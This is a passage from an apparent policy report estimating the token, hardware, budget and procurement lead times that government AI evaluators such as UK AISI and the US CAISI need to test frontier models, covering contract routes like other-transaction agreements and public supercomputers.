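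Making five attempts per task, as UK AISI now does in its capture-the-flag tests, would halve every figure. The software that turns a model into an agent also affects how much compute is needed. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison of agent set-ups in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold.

An evaluator can afford to run the 50-million-token version many times a year. But running the billion-token version on one model and one subject would use about a tenth of the $6 million a year that the Institute for Progress budgeted for compute at an equipped CAISI.

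### Tasks that need a billion tokens

Few government tests are that long yet, but the power law gives a rough idea of when they would be. The Last Ones would take a human about 20 hours and took a model at least 30 million tokens. A task 25 times as long, about three months of full-time work, would take at least 290 million to 750 million tokens. To see more than a lucky success, an evaluator would have to allow a billion or more.

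Epoch AI already tests tasks of this kind in MirrorCode, where a model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a set of bioinformatics tools in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If Opus 4.7 cost about as much per token as Opus 4.6, the run used roughly 300 million tokens, well short of the billions in UK AISI's rule of thumb. However, the model may have seen the original program in training, which would have made the task easier.

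Another MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. A government can easily afford that, but the time is a bigger problem because running more machines in parallel cannot shorten a single attempt. In a 30-day evaluation window, such a run would leave 11 days for everything else, including any second attempt that depended on the result of the first. Epoch AI now limits each attempt to seven days. Its leaderboard runs 30 tasks three times each with up to 10 billion tokens per attempt, or up to 900 billion tokens per model.

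Even tests with shorter attempts require running many attempts at once. The $80 Opus run used 100 million tokens in about 10 hours. At that speed, 780 attempts of 50 million tokens each take 3,900 hours in total, so an evaluator that wants to finish in two weeks has to run about 12 at once. With a billion tokens per attempt, it has to run about 230 at once. On a developer's API, whether it can do this depends on how many simultaneous requests the developer allows.

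### Hosting a model

An evaluator that hosts a trillion-parameter model needs about 1,000 GB of memory for the weights, at one byte each. A common type of server has eight accelerators with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total. The weights alone need 13 accelerators, so the evaluator would use two servers, which hold 1,280 GB and leave about 280 GB for everything else.

Much of that remaining memory goes to the text the model is working on. Each attempt needs its own memory for its history, so the amount remaining limits how many attempts can run at once.

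The memory a model needs depends as much on the number of bytes per parameter as on the number of parameters. At two bytes each, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB and needs four servers with 640 GB each. At half a byte, it takes up 500 GB and fits on one. But compressing a model that much can change how it behaves, and an evaluator would then be testing something slightly different from what the developer released. Newer accelerators have more memory, so fewer servers are needed.

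Chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 16 chips in two servers cost $480,000 before networking, power and security. That is about 15 times the price of running the 39-billion-token test through an API. The evaluator keeps the servers, but buying them for a single test of a closed model makes no financial sense. The reasons to buy them are to test models with public weights, to use them repeatedly, and to do work that an API does not allow, such as further training.

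Speed is harder to plan for than memory. In the 39-billion-token test, the model writes about 390 million tokens. To finish in two weeks, the servers have to produce about 320 tokens a second continuously, while also processing twice as much new input. The billion-token version needs about 6,400 a second. One copy of the model may not be fast enough with such long histories, so the evaluator may need several copies, each on two servers. The cluster of 128 to 512 GPUs in the Federation of American Scientists' memo would hold 8 to 32 copies if each GPU had 80 GB of memory. That looks adequate for one trillion-parameter model at a time, even on long tasks, but it leaves much less room for a model several times larger or for two major releases in the same month.

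### Falling prices and longer tasks

Tokens are getting cheaper. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it charged $15 per million tokens for input, $75 for output and $1.50 for cached input. About a year and a half later, it charges $4, $20 and $0.20 for Opus 5.5. For the mostly cached mix used above, the average price per million tokens fell from $2.58 to $0.49, a roughly threefold drop per year.

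The tasks that models can complete are also getting longer. UK AISI has estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks have doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Under the power law, tokens per attempt have to grow between 3.5-fold and 6-fold a year for tests to keep up with what models can do. A threefold fall in price does not quite offset that growth. If horizons grow 60% faster, as the estimates with larger budgets suggest, tokens would have to grow between 7-fold and 17-fold a year. This rough comparison uses one company's prices, but it suggests that the cost of testing models at the limit of their abilities is rising from a low base.

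*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also finds that the largest token budget a model can use effectively has grown over time. It finds no consistent trend in how much each token adds to performance.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, because newer models can cost less per token but more overall by producing more tokens. Partly for that reason, it finds a slower fall in cost than earlier studies did. Even a fast fall would help only with some tests. An evaluator checking whether a small open model can now do what last year's best model did will pay less each year, but one testing the newest model pays that model's price. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 for ordinary input and output. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, according to Bowley,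 so its ten attempts at The Last Ones would have cost about $4,000 at list price, compared with $800 for Opus 4.6.

### Getting the same answer from fewer tokens

UK AISI has built a tool called optstop to cut unnecessary attempts at evaluation tasks. Evaluators usually fix the number of attempts in advance, so they keep repeating tasks whose results are already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that optstop checks results as they come in and stops when further attempts would add little information.

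*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method. After each batch of attempts, optstop calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops the test when the interval is narrower than a target width, for example 5 percentage points (2.5 either side of the estimate), or when the interval has almost stopped narrowing. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end. When the success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that testing continues in case there is a rare success.

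Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, most with 200 questions and ten attempts at each. It would have cut the number of attempts by between 57% and 97%, and by between 59% and 84% with pass-or-fail scoring. Scores changed by less than one percentage point on average. But these were public benchmarks of questions and writing tasks, which are very different from a 50-million-token cyber-attack. Pilditch also notes that the tool will save less on tests with fewer questions or attempts.

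As a simplification, each attempt in the 780-attempt test can be treated as independent, with the same chance of success. If that chance is 50%, the interval at optstop's default 97% level would still extend almost 4 percentage points either side of the estimate after all 780 attempts, so a target of 2.5 points would never stop the test early. If the chance is 95%, about 360 attempts would be enough, less than half the plan. An evaluator would therefore save most on tasks that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and could save more by accepting a less precise estimate. Optstop does not shorten the longest single attempt, so it reduces costs more reliably than waiting time.

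Evaluators can also save tokens within each attempt. UK AISI is trying to define minimum informative budgets, the smallest at which a model has stopped solving new tasks. McFadyen and colleagues use a related check. They convert the points gained from the last doubling of the budget to a rate per tenfold increase, and treat a rate below one point as flat. By that standard, all ten models on the capture-the-flag suite were still improving at 50 million tokens. The minimum for cyber tests is therefore probably higher than the budget in the worked example.

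The other possibility is to forecast the result of a large budget from smaller ones. AISI says it is developing ways to do this, but lists the question as still open. Forecasting is plausible because each doubling of the budget brings a steady gain. An evaluator could run every attempt to 10 million tokens and extrapolate to 50 million, using a fifth of the tokens that full runs would need. How it counts tokens would hardly matter, since *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points out that including cached input shifts such a curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape.

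Forecasts are least reliable for the most important tasks. A line fitted to an average can predict that a model will solve a few more tasks with more tokens, but not which ones, and a government may care a great deal whether the extra success is a puzzle or a working attack on a corporate network. A forecast based on 10-million-token runs of The Last Ones could only have used the number of steps completed, because no model finished the attack with less than 30 million tokens. A cautious evaluator would use short runs to decide how to allocate its tokens, and still make full-length attempts on the hardest tasks.

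## Whether special contracts can shorten the wait

An evaluator that knows roughly how much compute it needs still has to find a supplier and sign an agreement. For a standard contract, US agencies follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook on how to invite offers, compare them and check a supplier's costs. Agreements known as "other transactions" fall outside the FAR. Congress first allowed them in the Defense Department in 1989, for research by its advanced research agency, DARPA. It later let the whole department use them, and for prototypes and production as well as research.

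### What the law allows

The Defense Department's powers come from two statutes. One of them, *Research projects* (section 4021 of the U.S. Code), lets the department sign research agreements that are not contracts, grants or cooperative agreements, and pay in advance. As far as practicable, the department should put in no more money than the other parties.

The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* (section 4022) covers prototypes and drops the rule on matching funds. Its broad definition of a prototype includes a proof of concept, a pilot or new use of commercial technology for defence purposes, a new process, and a demonstration that something is useful in operation. The project must make the department's personnel more effective or improve equipment that the department uses or plans to acquire.

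At least one of four conditions must also hold:

- A "nontraditional defense contractor" or a non-profit research institution plays a significant part.
- Every significant participant outside government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

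A cloud company can often meet the first condition, because a firm of any size counts as "nontraditional" if it has not recently done defence work under the full federal cost-accounting standards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, lists Microsoft as nontraditional in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), with $1.7 billion from such agreements in four years.

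Officials negotiate the terms instead of inserting standard clauses, but they must still use competition as far as practicable, and procurement ethics rules still apply. Agreements above $5 million normally let GAO examine the records, and those above $100 million need a senior official's written approval. An evaluator would rarely reach that level, since 512 accelerators at $30,000 each cost about $15 million.

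If the department chose the participants by competition and they completed the prototype successfully, it can save more time by giving them a production agreement without a new competition. "Production" here includes continuing or expanding the use of the result, so it could cover a computing service. A 2025 bill, the FoRGED Act, would have allowed production agreements with no prototype first, but the defence act of December 2025 did not make that change to section 4022, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code.

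### From problem to signature

The Pentagon founded the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the military. DIU signs other transactions through a procedure called a commercial solutions opening. This procedure is only a way to invite and choose offers, and it can also lead to a standard contract (Washburn, Colavito and colleagues, *Commercial Solutions Opening*, 2025).

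If a defence agency wanted an isolated computing environment for testing frontier models, DIU would first help it define the problem and check that companies sell something that could solve it, under the process described in GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). This stage has no target time. DIU officials had discussed the options for one project, a kind of internet in space, with industry for years.

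DIU would then publish a broad problem statement, without detailed specifications, for about ten business days. Companies typically reply with no more than five pages or 15 slides. DIU gets anywhere from 5 to more than 100 replies, according to the Canadian Commercial Corporation's *How to work with U.S. DoD's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU)*. It invites the most promising companies to pitch, asks the successful ones for full proposals, then negotiates and signs a contract. It aims to do all this within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal. Building and testing the prototype should take another 12 to 24 months.

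DIU has usually missed the signing target. GAO found that 85% of the 450 awards DIU made between fiscal years 2016 and 2023 took more than 90 days, with an average of about 172. Adding two weeks for the solicitation gives roughly six months from publication to signature, not counting the time spent defining the problem. DIU officials looked into the causes and kept the target, but described it as an ideal they could not reach in the near term. The Department of War's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2021), a page for companies, still advertises awards "in as few as 60-90 days".

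Other defence offices have had mixed results. Washburn and colleagues studied bulletins from quarterly meetings where contracting staff discussed their experiences. Some offices made competitive awards within 60 days. Others reported that holding workshops and drafting problem statements stretched the process over many months, and one needed a large team to read more than 500 submissions. In the fastest case, ten small businesses pitched to a joint military base at a single event, and five left with a one-page contract and a first payment. The meetings were held partly to share success stories, so the bulletins may make openings look faster than they usually are.

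### Recorded award times

GAO also gives award times for other groups of agreements. None is a representative sample.

| Agreements | Time to award |
|---|---|
| Selected weapon programmes, GAO's 2025 report | about 1 to 16 months |
| 11 prototype agreements, earlier GAO report | 45 to 370 days |
| Covid-19 vaccine agreements | 27 days to 8 months |
| DIU awards, 2016–2023 | about 172 days on average |

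Even the fastest vaccine agreement, signed in an emergency, would use up most of a 30-day evaluation window.

Officials told GAO that these agreements saved time. One said proposals arrived one to two months after a solicitation, compared with three to six months for a standard contract. A Space Force team expected to spend five months choosing a supplier, but cut two to three months from that by hearing oral presentations. Army officials said their internal reviews were at least two months shorter. These savings depend on officials' estimates of how long a standard contract would have taken, and GAO did not compare matched projects.

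Other transactions are not always faster than standard contracts, according to the Pentagon's own guide. Every term is negotiable, and negotiation can take longer than accepting standard clauses. A programme can also lose time later if it moves to a standard contract for production. Ten of the 18 weapon programmes in GAO's sample had done so or planned to, and one reported that meeting the extra FAR requirements had added up to three months.

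### Criticisms and replies

Defense Department commitments through prototype and production agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, of which about $2 billion was for production. In March 2025 the defence secretary made other transactions the default for a major class of software programmes, and in April the president ordered the department to prefer them more widely. But by December, GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in their use.

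Auditors have long objected that the department knows too little about what it gets for this money. The department told Congress that 48 standard production contracts had grown out of prototype agreements, but GAO found that only seven of them were standard production contracts. About half of prototype spending goes through consortia, groups of companies under a common manager. In 395 of 2,431 consortium records, officials had named the manager instead of the company doing the work. The department accepted GAO's recommendations on both problems and had already added a missing field to its data request.

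Price is another concern. An official who had signed a production agreement thought a standard contract would have got the government a better deal, because the supplier would have had to reveal more about its costs. This matters less for rented accelerators, since an evaluator can compare cloud companies' list prices. Termination is a bigger concern for an evaluator, because some other transaction agreements let the supplier withdraw without the government's consent, so a cloud company could in principle leave just before a major model release. The evaluator can negotiate a notice period, but it needs an experienced official to do so, and one defence office told GAO it had turned down requests for production agreements because it had too few experienced officials.

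Critics also doubt that the agreements attract many new suppliers. Agreements with significant nontraditional participation received about 94% of the money, but the department doesn't know how much of it reached nontraditional firms. Established contractors such as Raytheon and Lockheed Martin led most of the programmes in GAO's sample. Officials reply that the nontraditional firms supplied specialised parts and expertise the projects depended on.

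Some of the projects failed outright. The Army cancelled a howitzer in 2023 after its upgraded gun could not withstand repeated firing. GAO blames immature technology, not the type of agreement. Defence officials accept more generally that a well-written agreement "cannot compensate for a poorly planned acquisition".

### The Pentagon's agreements with AI developers

Frontier developers have signed other transactions. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) announced a $200 million prototype agreement with OpenAI for AI to use in warfighting and office work. The department committed $1,999,998 at signature, about 1% of the announced value. HigherGov, which compiles federal contract data, lists a potential value of $1,999,999 and an end date that has moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The most likely explanation is that $200 million was a ceiling on later orders and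 that HigherGov's record counts only orders already placed.

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. Anthropic describes its award as a two-year prototype other transaction, and OpenAI's is also known to be an other transaction. The legal form of Google's and xAI's awards is less clear. Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google's public-sector business, calls Google's award a contract, and Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, calls xAI's one too. But the Pentagon's announcement used the word "contract" for all four awards, including the two known to be other transactions.

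In October 2025, US Cyber Command signed a smaller agreement with OpenAI, a one-year other transaction for "AI platform training", and committed the full $3.5 million upfront (HigherGov, 2025).

These records leave out when officials began work on the agreements, so we can't measure lead time from them. They do show that frontier developers will accept this type of agreement. The Pentagon was buying AI for its own missions, but an evaluator could use the same type of agreement to buy test access, with terms that guarantee a number of simultaneous requests.

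### Whether CAISSI could use one

CAISI cannot use section 4022 because it is part of NIST, and only Defense Department officials can use that section. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and could use it if the defense secretary designated one of the agency's officials.

NIST has had its own power since August 2022 under the U.S. Code to enter into "other transactions, as may be necessary in the conduct of its work", on terms it considers appropriate. Its work under the same statute includes developing methods for testing systems and studying computer systems, which plainly covers evaluating AI models. The clause sets no conditions on who takes part. It also doesn't mention prototypes, so NIST would not have to argue that rented cloud capacity is one. Another provision of the Code requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress each year on how NIST uses this power.

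The clause is broad, but it does not list the procurement rules that such a transaction is exempt from or set out a procedure for follow-on orders. A cautious official might also struggle to explain why a special agreement is "necessary" for a service that any company can rent.

Commerce has a second power to use other transactions, under the U.S. Code's *Additional authorities*, but the wording limits it to Commerce's duties under the chapter on semiconductors. MITRE's *Agencies Authorized to Use OT's* lists this power as having no limitations, but given that wording, it would not normally cover compute for AI tests. Still, part of NIST has gained some practice through this power. NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026) offers other transactions for microelectronics research and prototypes.

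The Energy Department, whose laboratories appear in several plans for AI testing, has rarely used its other transaction authority unless Congress told it to, according to the EFI Foundation's *Untapped Benefits of DOE's Other Transaction Authority* (2026).

CAISI, as it was then called, began its search for compute in the ordinary way. NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), open from 24 February to 10 March, sought companies that could host open-weight models for it. MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that the models were for evaluations of national security risks. The Department of Commerce notice listed fast hosting on demand, direct access to GPUs, no retention of test data and prices in line with the industry's as requirements. NIST described it as market research under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, with no commitment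 to buy.

That list mostly describes a standard commercial service, which would be a weak candidate for a prototype under the defence statute. If the NSA rents ordinary GPU servers to run tests it already has, it is not trying out anything new. A lawyer could argue that testing frontier models is a new defence use of commercial technology, but that reasoning would make almost any purchase for a new task a prototype. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* reports a concern that Congress could restrict the authority if the department seems to abuse it.

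A secure test environment fits the definition much better. If a cloud company scaled up the secure enclave that OpenMined tried with GPT-2, so that it could hold a frontier model and classified questions, a first trial with a few models would count as a pilot. The department could then keep renting the environment under a follow-on agreement, provided it had chosen the company by competition and the trial succeeded. GAO describes a similar case, in which a defence agency developed a secure, cloud-based system under a prototype agreement, adapted it for several offices and moved to a production agreement.

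### Ordinary ways to buy

Small purchases hardly need a special contract. The 39-billion-token test discussed earlier costs about $31,000, and US agencies can use simplified procedures for purchases of up to $350,000. For commercial products and services, they can use similar procedures for purchases of several million dollars.

A NIST laboratory's recent purchase suggests how quickly an ordinary request can proceed. Govly's *NIST Solicitation* (2026) lists a computer with Nvidia accelerators for research on 3D printing. NIST posted the request on 12 May and asked for quotes by 27 May. That gave vendors 15 days, about as long as DIU leaves its problem statements open. The listing does not show when NIST signed a contract or when the computer arrived.

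Agencies can also order from a schedule, a catalogue with terms and prices that the General Services Administration (GSA) has already negotiated with suppliers. GSA (2025) used this route to offer ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, and Mathews reports that xAI joined the schedule in July 2025. These offers are for everyday office use, but an evaluator may need direct control of the accelerators or a model with its misuse filters switched off, and would have to check whether the schedule covers these.

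An existing cloud contract can be quicker still, because officials have already held the competition and need only place an order. Defense Department agencies, for example, can order classified and unclassified cloud services under contracts the department signed with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. An evaluator without such a contract can pay another agency to provide computing or place the order. The Economy Act allows this if the other agency can do the job and a company could not do it as conveniently or cheaply. Paying another agency for computing works best when that agency already has spare machines. The available routes also change over time. NITAAC, the health department's technology buying centre, closed its government-wide contracts on 29 October 2026 and directed future purchases to GSA and other agencies.

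Other transactions are specific to American law. British departments often buy cloud services through framework agreements, in which a central buyer has already approved suppliers and settled most of the terms. Under the G-Cloud frameworks, a department compares the listed services and orders the one that best meets its needs. UK AISI could rent extra accelerators this way when its share of the public supercomputers is fully used, if a listed supplier has enough of them and meets the institute's security rules.

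Public bodies already mix these methods. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) reports that some US agencies signed new contracts for AI while others took up offers from industry. According to NIST (2026), GSA and CAISI have worked together since March 2026 on guidance for agencies that buy AI. That work does not include buying compute for CAISI.

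For standard capacity, an order under an existing contract will probably be faster than a new other transaction, because DIU's average of 172 days includes a competition that the existing contract has already been through. An other transaction helps more when the evaluator wants something unusual, such as hosting an unreleased model on government-controlled machines. The freedom to negotiate is most useful when standard intellectual property clauses would put a company off, as they can.

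### Delays that remain after signing

The type of contract affects only part of the wait. Suppose an evaluator waits eight months for money, spends six months reaching an agreement and needs another six for delivery, installation and security approval. Reaching the agreement in one month would reduce the total from 20 months to 15. If the money is available and the evaluator rents machines that already have security approval, the same saving cuts the wait from six months to one.

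One defence office in the study by Washburn and colleagues waited eight months for funding after it had run a commercial solutions opening. No contract lets an agency spend money that Congress has not provided, and, as with OpenAI's agreement, little of an announced ceiling may be available at first. A partner with money can help, as DIU did when it paid from its own budget for an urgent project because one of its partners had no funds ready.

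Security approval is a separate step. A government system usually needs an authorisation to operate, an official's decision that its security risks are acceptable. Washburn and colleagues list this among the complications of openings. An evaluator can save time by choosing a supplier whose system is already approved. In its notice, CAISI asked hosts to meet a NIST standard for protecting sensitive unclassified information, which rules out some suppliers but may avoid a long delay fixing security gaps later. Classified work also needs approved premises, which have to be built if none exist.

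A special contract doesn't increase the supply of chips, so the evaluator still joins the same queue as other customers, most of whom order far more. Section 4021 lets the Defense Department pay in advance, which might help it reserve a place, but NIST's clause doesn't mention advance payment. Accepting more than one model of chip can help under any type of contract. The NIST laboratory asked for Nvidia's H200 but listed the newer B300 as an alternative, so a shortage of one would not necessarily have stopped the purchase.

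The power an evaluator needs depends on the size of the order. A server with eight accelerators can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the two servers that hold a trillion-parameter model need about 20, which many existing data centres could supply. A cluster of 512 accelerators needs about 640 kilowatts, not counting cooling. If the building lacks that capacity, the evaluator has to wait for electrical work or put the machines somewhere else. Renting avoids that wait if the cloud company has powered machines available.

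## What governments have obtained so far, and how long it took

Governments already run machines far larger than the testing clusters that think tanks propose. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 accelerators, more than ten times the 512 at the top of the range the Federation of American Scientists proposes. The time these machines took to build is a fair guide to how fast a government can install compute, although a supercomputer is a bigger construction job than a test cluster. But evaluators get only part of these machines. In the United States, the testing centre's budget is so small that Congress's yearly argument over it matters more than any supercomputer.

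### How long public machines took

The table covers the main British machines, three systems that the US Energy Department announced with chip companies, and the largest European system. Planned dates are those the governments or their partners published.

| System | Announced | Funding | Contract | First use | Full use | Months from announcement to first / full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
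| Isambard-AI, Bristol | Sep 2023 | Mar 2023 budget | Nov 2023 | May 2024 | Jul 2025 | 8 / 22 |
| National supercomputer, Edinburgh | Oct 2023 | Mar 2023, withdrawn Aug 2024, restored Jun 2025 | – | 2027 (plan) | – | 39–50 / – |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Oct 2025 | Shared with AMD | Partnership, Oct 2025 | Early 2026 (plan) | – | about 6 / – |
| Equinox, Argonne | Oct 2025 | Shared with Nvidia and Oracle | Partnership, Oct 2025 | First half of 2026 (plan) | – | up to 8 / – |
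| Discovery, Oak Ridge | Oct 2025 | Shared with AMD | Partnership, Oct 2025 | 2028 (plan, delivery) | 2029 (plan) | 27 or more / 39 or more |
| JUPITER, Jülich | Jun 2022 | EU and Germany | Oct 2023 | May 2024 (test module) | Sep 2025 | 23 / 39 |

The British government set aside about £900 million in its March 2023 budget for a very large supercomputer and a pool of AI machines. It chose Bristol as a site that September, and in November it announced that the computer maker HPE would build Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes the machine as a £225 million national facility. A first section with 168 accelerators was running by May 2024, and the whole machine opened on 17 July 2025.

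JUPITER, in Germany, is a useful comparison because it uses the same type of Nvidia chip, about 24,000 of them. It took 39 months from the choice of site to its inauguration, against 22 for Isambard-AI. Most of the difference came before the contract. JUPITER's organisers took 16 months to get from a site to a contract, and the British took two. Counting from the March budget instead, the British took about eight months, which is still half the German figure. Once the suppliers had signed, JUPITER needed 23 months and Isambard-AI 20, even though JUPITER is more than four times as large.

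Edinburgh's machine had the same budget and nearly the same start date as Bristol's Isambard-AI. The government picked Edinburgh in October 2023. In August 2024 a new government cancelled the project, saying that its predecessor had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building. Ten months later the same government revived the project with up to £750 million, and its compute roadmap scheduled the machine for 2027. The 2024 cuts did not affect Isambard-AI because its money was already committed. An evaluator that relies on a public machine therefore has more reason to care whether there is a signed contract for it than how much money was announced.

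The US Energy Department announced its systems over two days in October 2025. Lux and Discovery, both built with the chip company AMD, are for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia accelerators, is for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and the department plans to follow it with Solstice, a machine ten times as large. The planned lead times for Lux and Equinox are the shortest in the table, but also the least certain because they are targets rather than recorded times.

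All of these figures probably understate the true lead time, because they leave out the time officials and companies must have spent negotiating before they announced anything. This matters most for the American partnerships, where the announcement came at the end of the negotiations, whereas in Bristol it came before the contract.

### Why some were quicker

Lux and Discovery show the effect of product choice most clearly, because they share a laboratory, a chip company and an announcement. Lux uses accelerators that AMD was already selling. Discovery depends on a later generation of chips, so nobody could have delivered it in 2026 at any price. An evaluator that accepts what is on sale today avoids that wait, but starts with hardware that is closer to being replaced.

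The department's partnerships with companies also saved time, because it did not have to wait for Congress to fund a whole supercomputer. The companies supply the machines and much of the capital, the laboratory supplies the site and the power, and both share the computing time. CAISSI would find this hard to copy, because a chip company gains prestige and capacity from a giant machine at a national laboratory, but little from a few dozen servers used for part of the year to test its customers' models.

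Bristol saved time by using a modular data centre from HPE, which arrives in prefabricated parts that workers assemble on site, so it could install the computers without first finishing a conventional hall. The university also opened a small section of Isambard-AI first. The 168 accelerators running in May 2024 were only 3% of the eventual machine, but they exceeded the 128 at the bottom of the Federation of American Scientists' range. The useful figure for an evaluator is therefore the eight months it took to open that section rather than the 22 months it took to complete the machine.

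A cluster of that size also avoids some of the delays in the table because it can go into an existing data centre. Six to eight months looks like a reasonable guess for a government that has its money ready, knows which chips it wants and already has a powered room, though very few evaluators start with the money ready. That timeline is too slow for a 30-day evaluation window but fast enough for a yearly testing programme.

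### Who gets time on the British machines

The AI Security Institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute. That figure is the full value of two programmes, the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme, and the institute's share of them is much smaller. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, about 15% of the total, and the revived Edinburgh machine has yet to open. The institute lists this access separately from its budget of £66 million a year, so it presumably does not pay for computing time from that budget. The budget does cover other expenses, including more than £15 million in research grants.

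Scientists and, increasingly, companies use the same machines. In 2026 the government launched a £500 million fund, Sovereign AI, to back British AI start-ups. The University of Bristol says that each company can receive up to a million free GPU hours, mostly to train models. It names six start-ups that were to get supercomputer time in the first round, and a seventh, Callosum, in which the fund bought a stake. One of the six, Cosine, which makes coding tools, received 500,000 hours on Isambard-AI, according to *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026). The fund's venture arm also has an option to invest in Cosine's next funding round, which gives the government a financial interest in how well the company uses its hours.

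These awards are large for the companies but take up a modest share of the machine's capacity. Its 5,448 accelerators could provide at most 47.7 million GPU hours a year, or somewhat less after maintenance.

| Use | GPU hours | Share of Isambard-AI's year |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine's award | 500,000 | 1.0% |
| Largest award to one start-up | 1 million | 2.1% |
| Six start-ups at the maximum | 6 million | 12.6% |
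| 128 accelerators all year | 1.1 million | 2.3% |
| 512 accelerators all year | 4.5 million | 9.4% |

The largest award to a single start-up is nearly as much computing power as the smaller of the two testing clusters would provide in a year. A government that can give that much to a company with a promising coding tool clearly has enough to supply its own evaluator.

UK AISI does not publish how many GPU hours it uses, but a rough calculation suggests that the yearly total is not its main difficulty. Each GPU in Isambard-AI has 96 GB of memory, so a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on three four-GPU nodes. Running one copy for two weeks takes about 4,000 GPU hours, and running ten takes about 40,000, less than a tenth of Cosine's award.

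Timing is harder, because those ten copies need 120 accelerators at once, in a fortnight that the institute can't choose. Shared supercomputers usually queue jobs and limit how long each may run. Both are a problem for an evaluator, especially when one attempt at a task may last for days. Priority access lets the institute skip the queue, though it may still have to wait for running jobs to finish. The dedicated share promised in the government's roadmap would solve this if the institute can keep those accelerators idle until it needs them, or use them for work that it is willing to interrupt.

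The institute can use Isambard-AI for open-weight models, grading and research, but testing a closed model such as Mythos Preview still depends on the developer's servers.

### Shared machines elsewhere

The EU owns supercomputers jointly with member states through a body called EuroHPC, which paid for about half of JUPITER. A testing cluster of 128 accelerators would be about 0.5% of that machine, or 1% of the EU's half. The AI Office is still in a weaker position than UK AISI, because EuroHPC mainly gives out time through calls for researchers and companies, with special routes for start-ups. An office that supervises AI developers fits none of these well. Its most plausible route is the special access that EuroHPC keeps for emergencies and for projects the EU considers strategic. Such a request would have to be settled well before a developer hands over a model.

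In America, 128 accelerators would be 1.3% of Equinox, one of the Energy Department's new systems. The department presented these systems as tools for fusion, materials, medicine and national security, and testing commercial AI models could count as national security work. CAISI would still need an agreement with the department, whose laboratories have their own users and whose industrial partners use some of the computing time.

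The law that funds CAISI also funds computing for other government programs. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, which covers the 2026 spending bill for commerce, justice and science, lists at least $50 million for NASA's high-end computing, $45 million for research supercomputing at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and $30 million for a pilot program that gives American researchers access to AI resources. CAISI's entire budget, including salaries, was a third of the pilot program's.

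### What CAISSI has to spend

Five different figures for the American centre's budget are in circulation, and most of the differences have simple explanations.

The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law provides "up to" $10 million for CAISI, so NIST could have given CAISI less.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which reached Congress in April 2026, puts CAISI's existing base at $11 million and requests another $16.053 million, for a total of $27 million. Two months later, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave the requested total as $28 million. Gates and Szakal are the head of NIST's budget office and its director for policy, so both totals come from within NIST.

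The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, splits the $17 million rise in NIST's whole AI programme into $16.053 million for CAISI and $0.947 million of adjustments, mostly for inflation. Adding both amounts to the $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 law gives exactly $27 million. The $11 million base seems to include the adjustments already, so adding the full $17 million to it would count them twice and give $28 million. If that is where the $28 million figure came from, $27 million is correct.

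The Institute for Progress gives the remaining estimate, about $15 million for fiscal 2026, which may include money CAISI receives from outside its own budget line. The choice of figure affects comparisons with Britain. Transformer's statement that UK AISI has almost six times the funding is consistent with the $15 million estimate. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), uses $10 million and puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one.

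Congress gave NIST's AI programme $51.0 million in 2025, but the agency committed only $38.2 million of it that year. The programme had 81 posts and the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. NIST planned to catch up in 2026 by committing $70.0 million, more than that year's new appropriation of $56.0 million. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, not just CAISI, but they suggest that an agency can receive money for AI and still struggle to hire people and acquire machines within the year.

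ABC News reports that CAISI's director left within days of being hired in April 2026, that the next one resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST has been filling in. A centre without a permanent director can still sign a contract for servers, but it is less likely to push for a bigger one or commit to a purchase that its next director may not want.

### What the increase would buy

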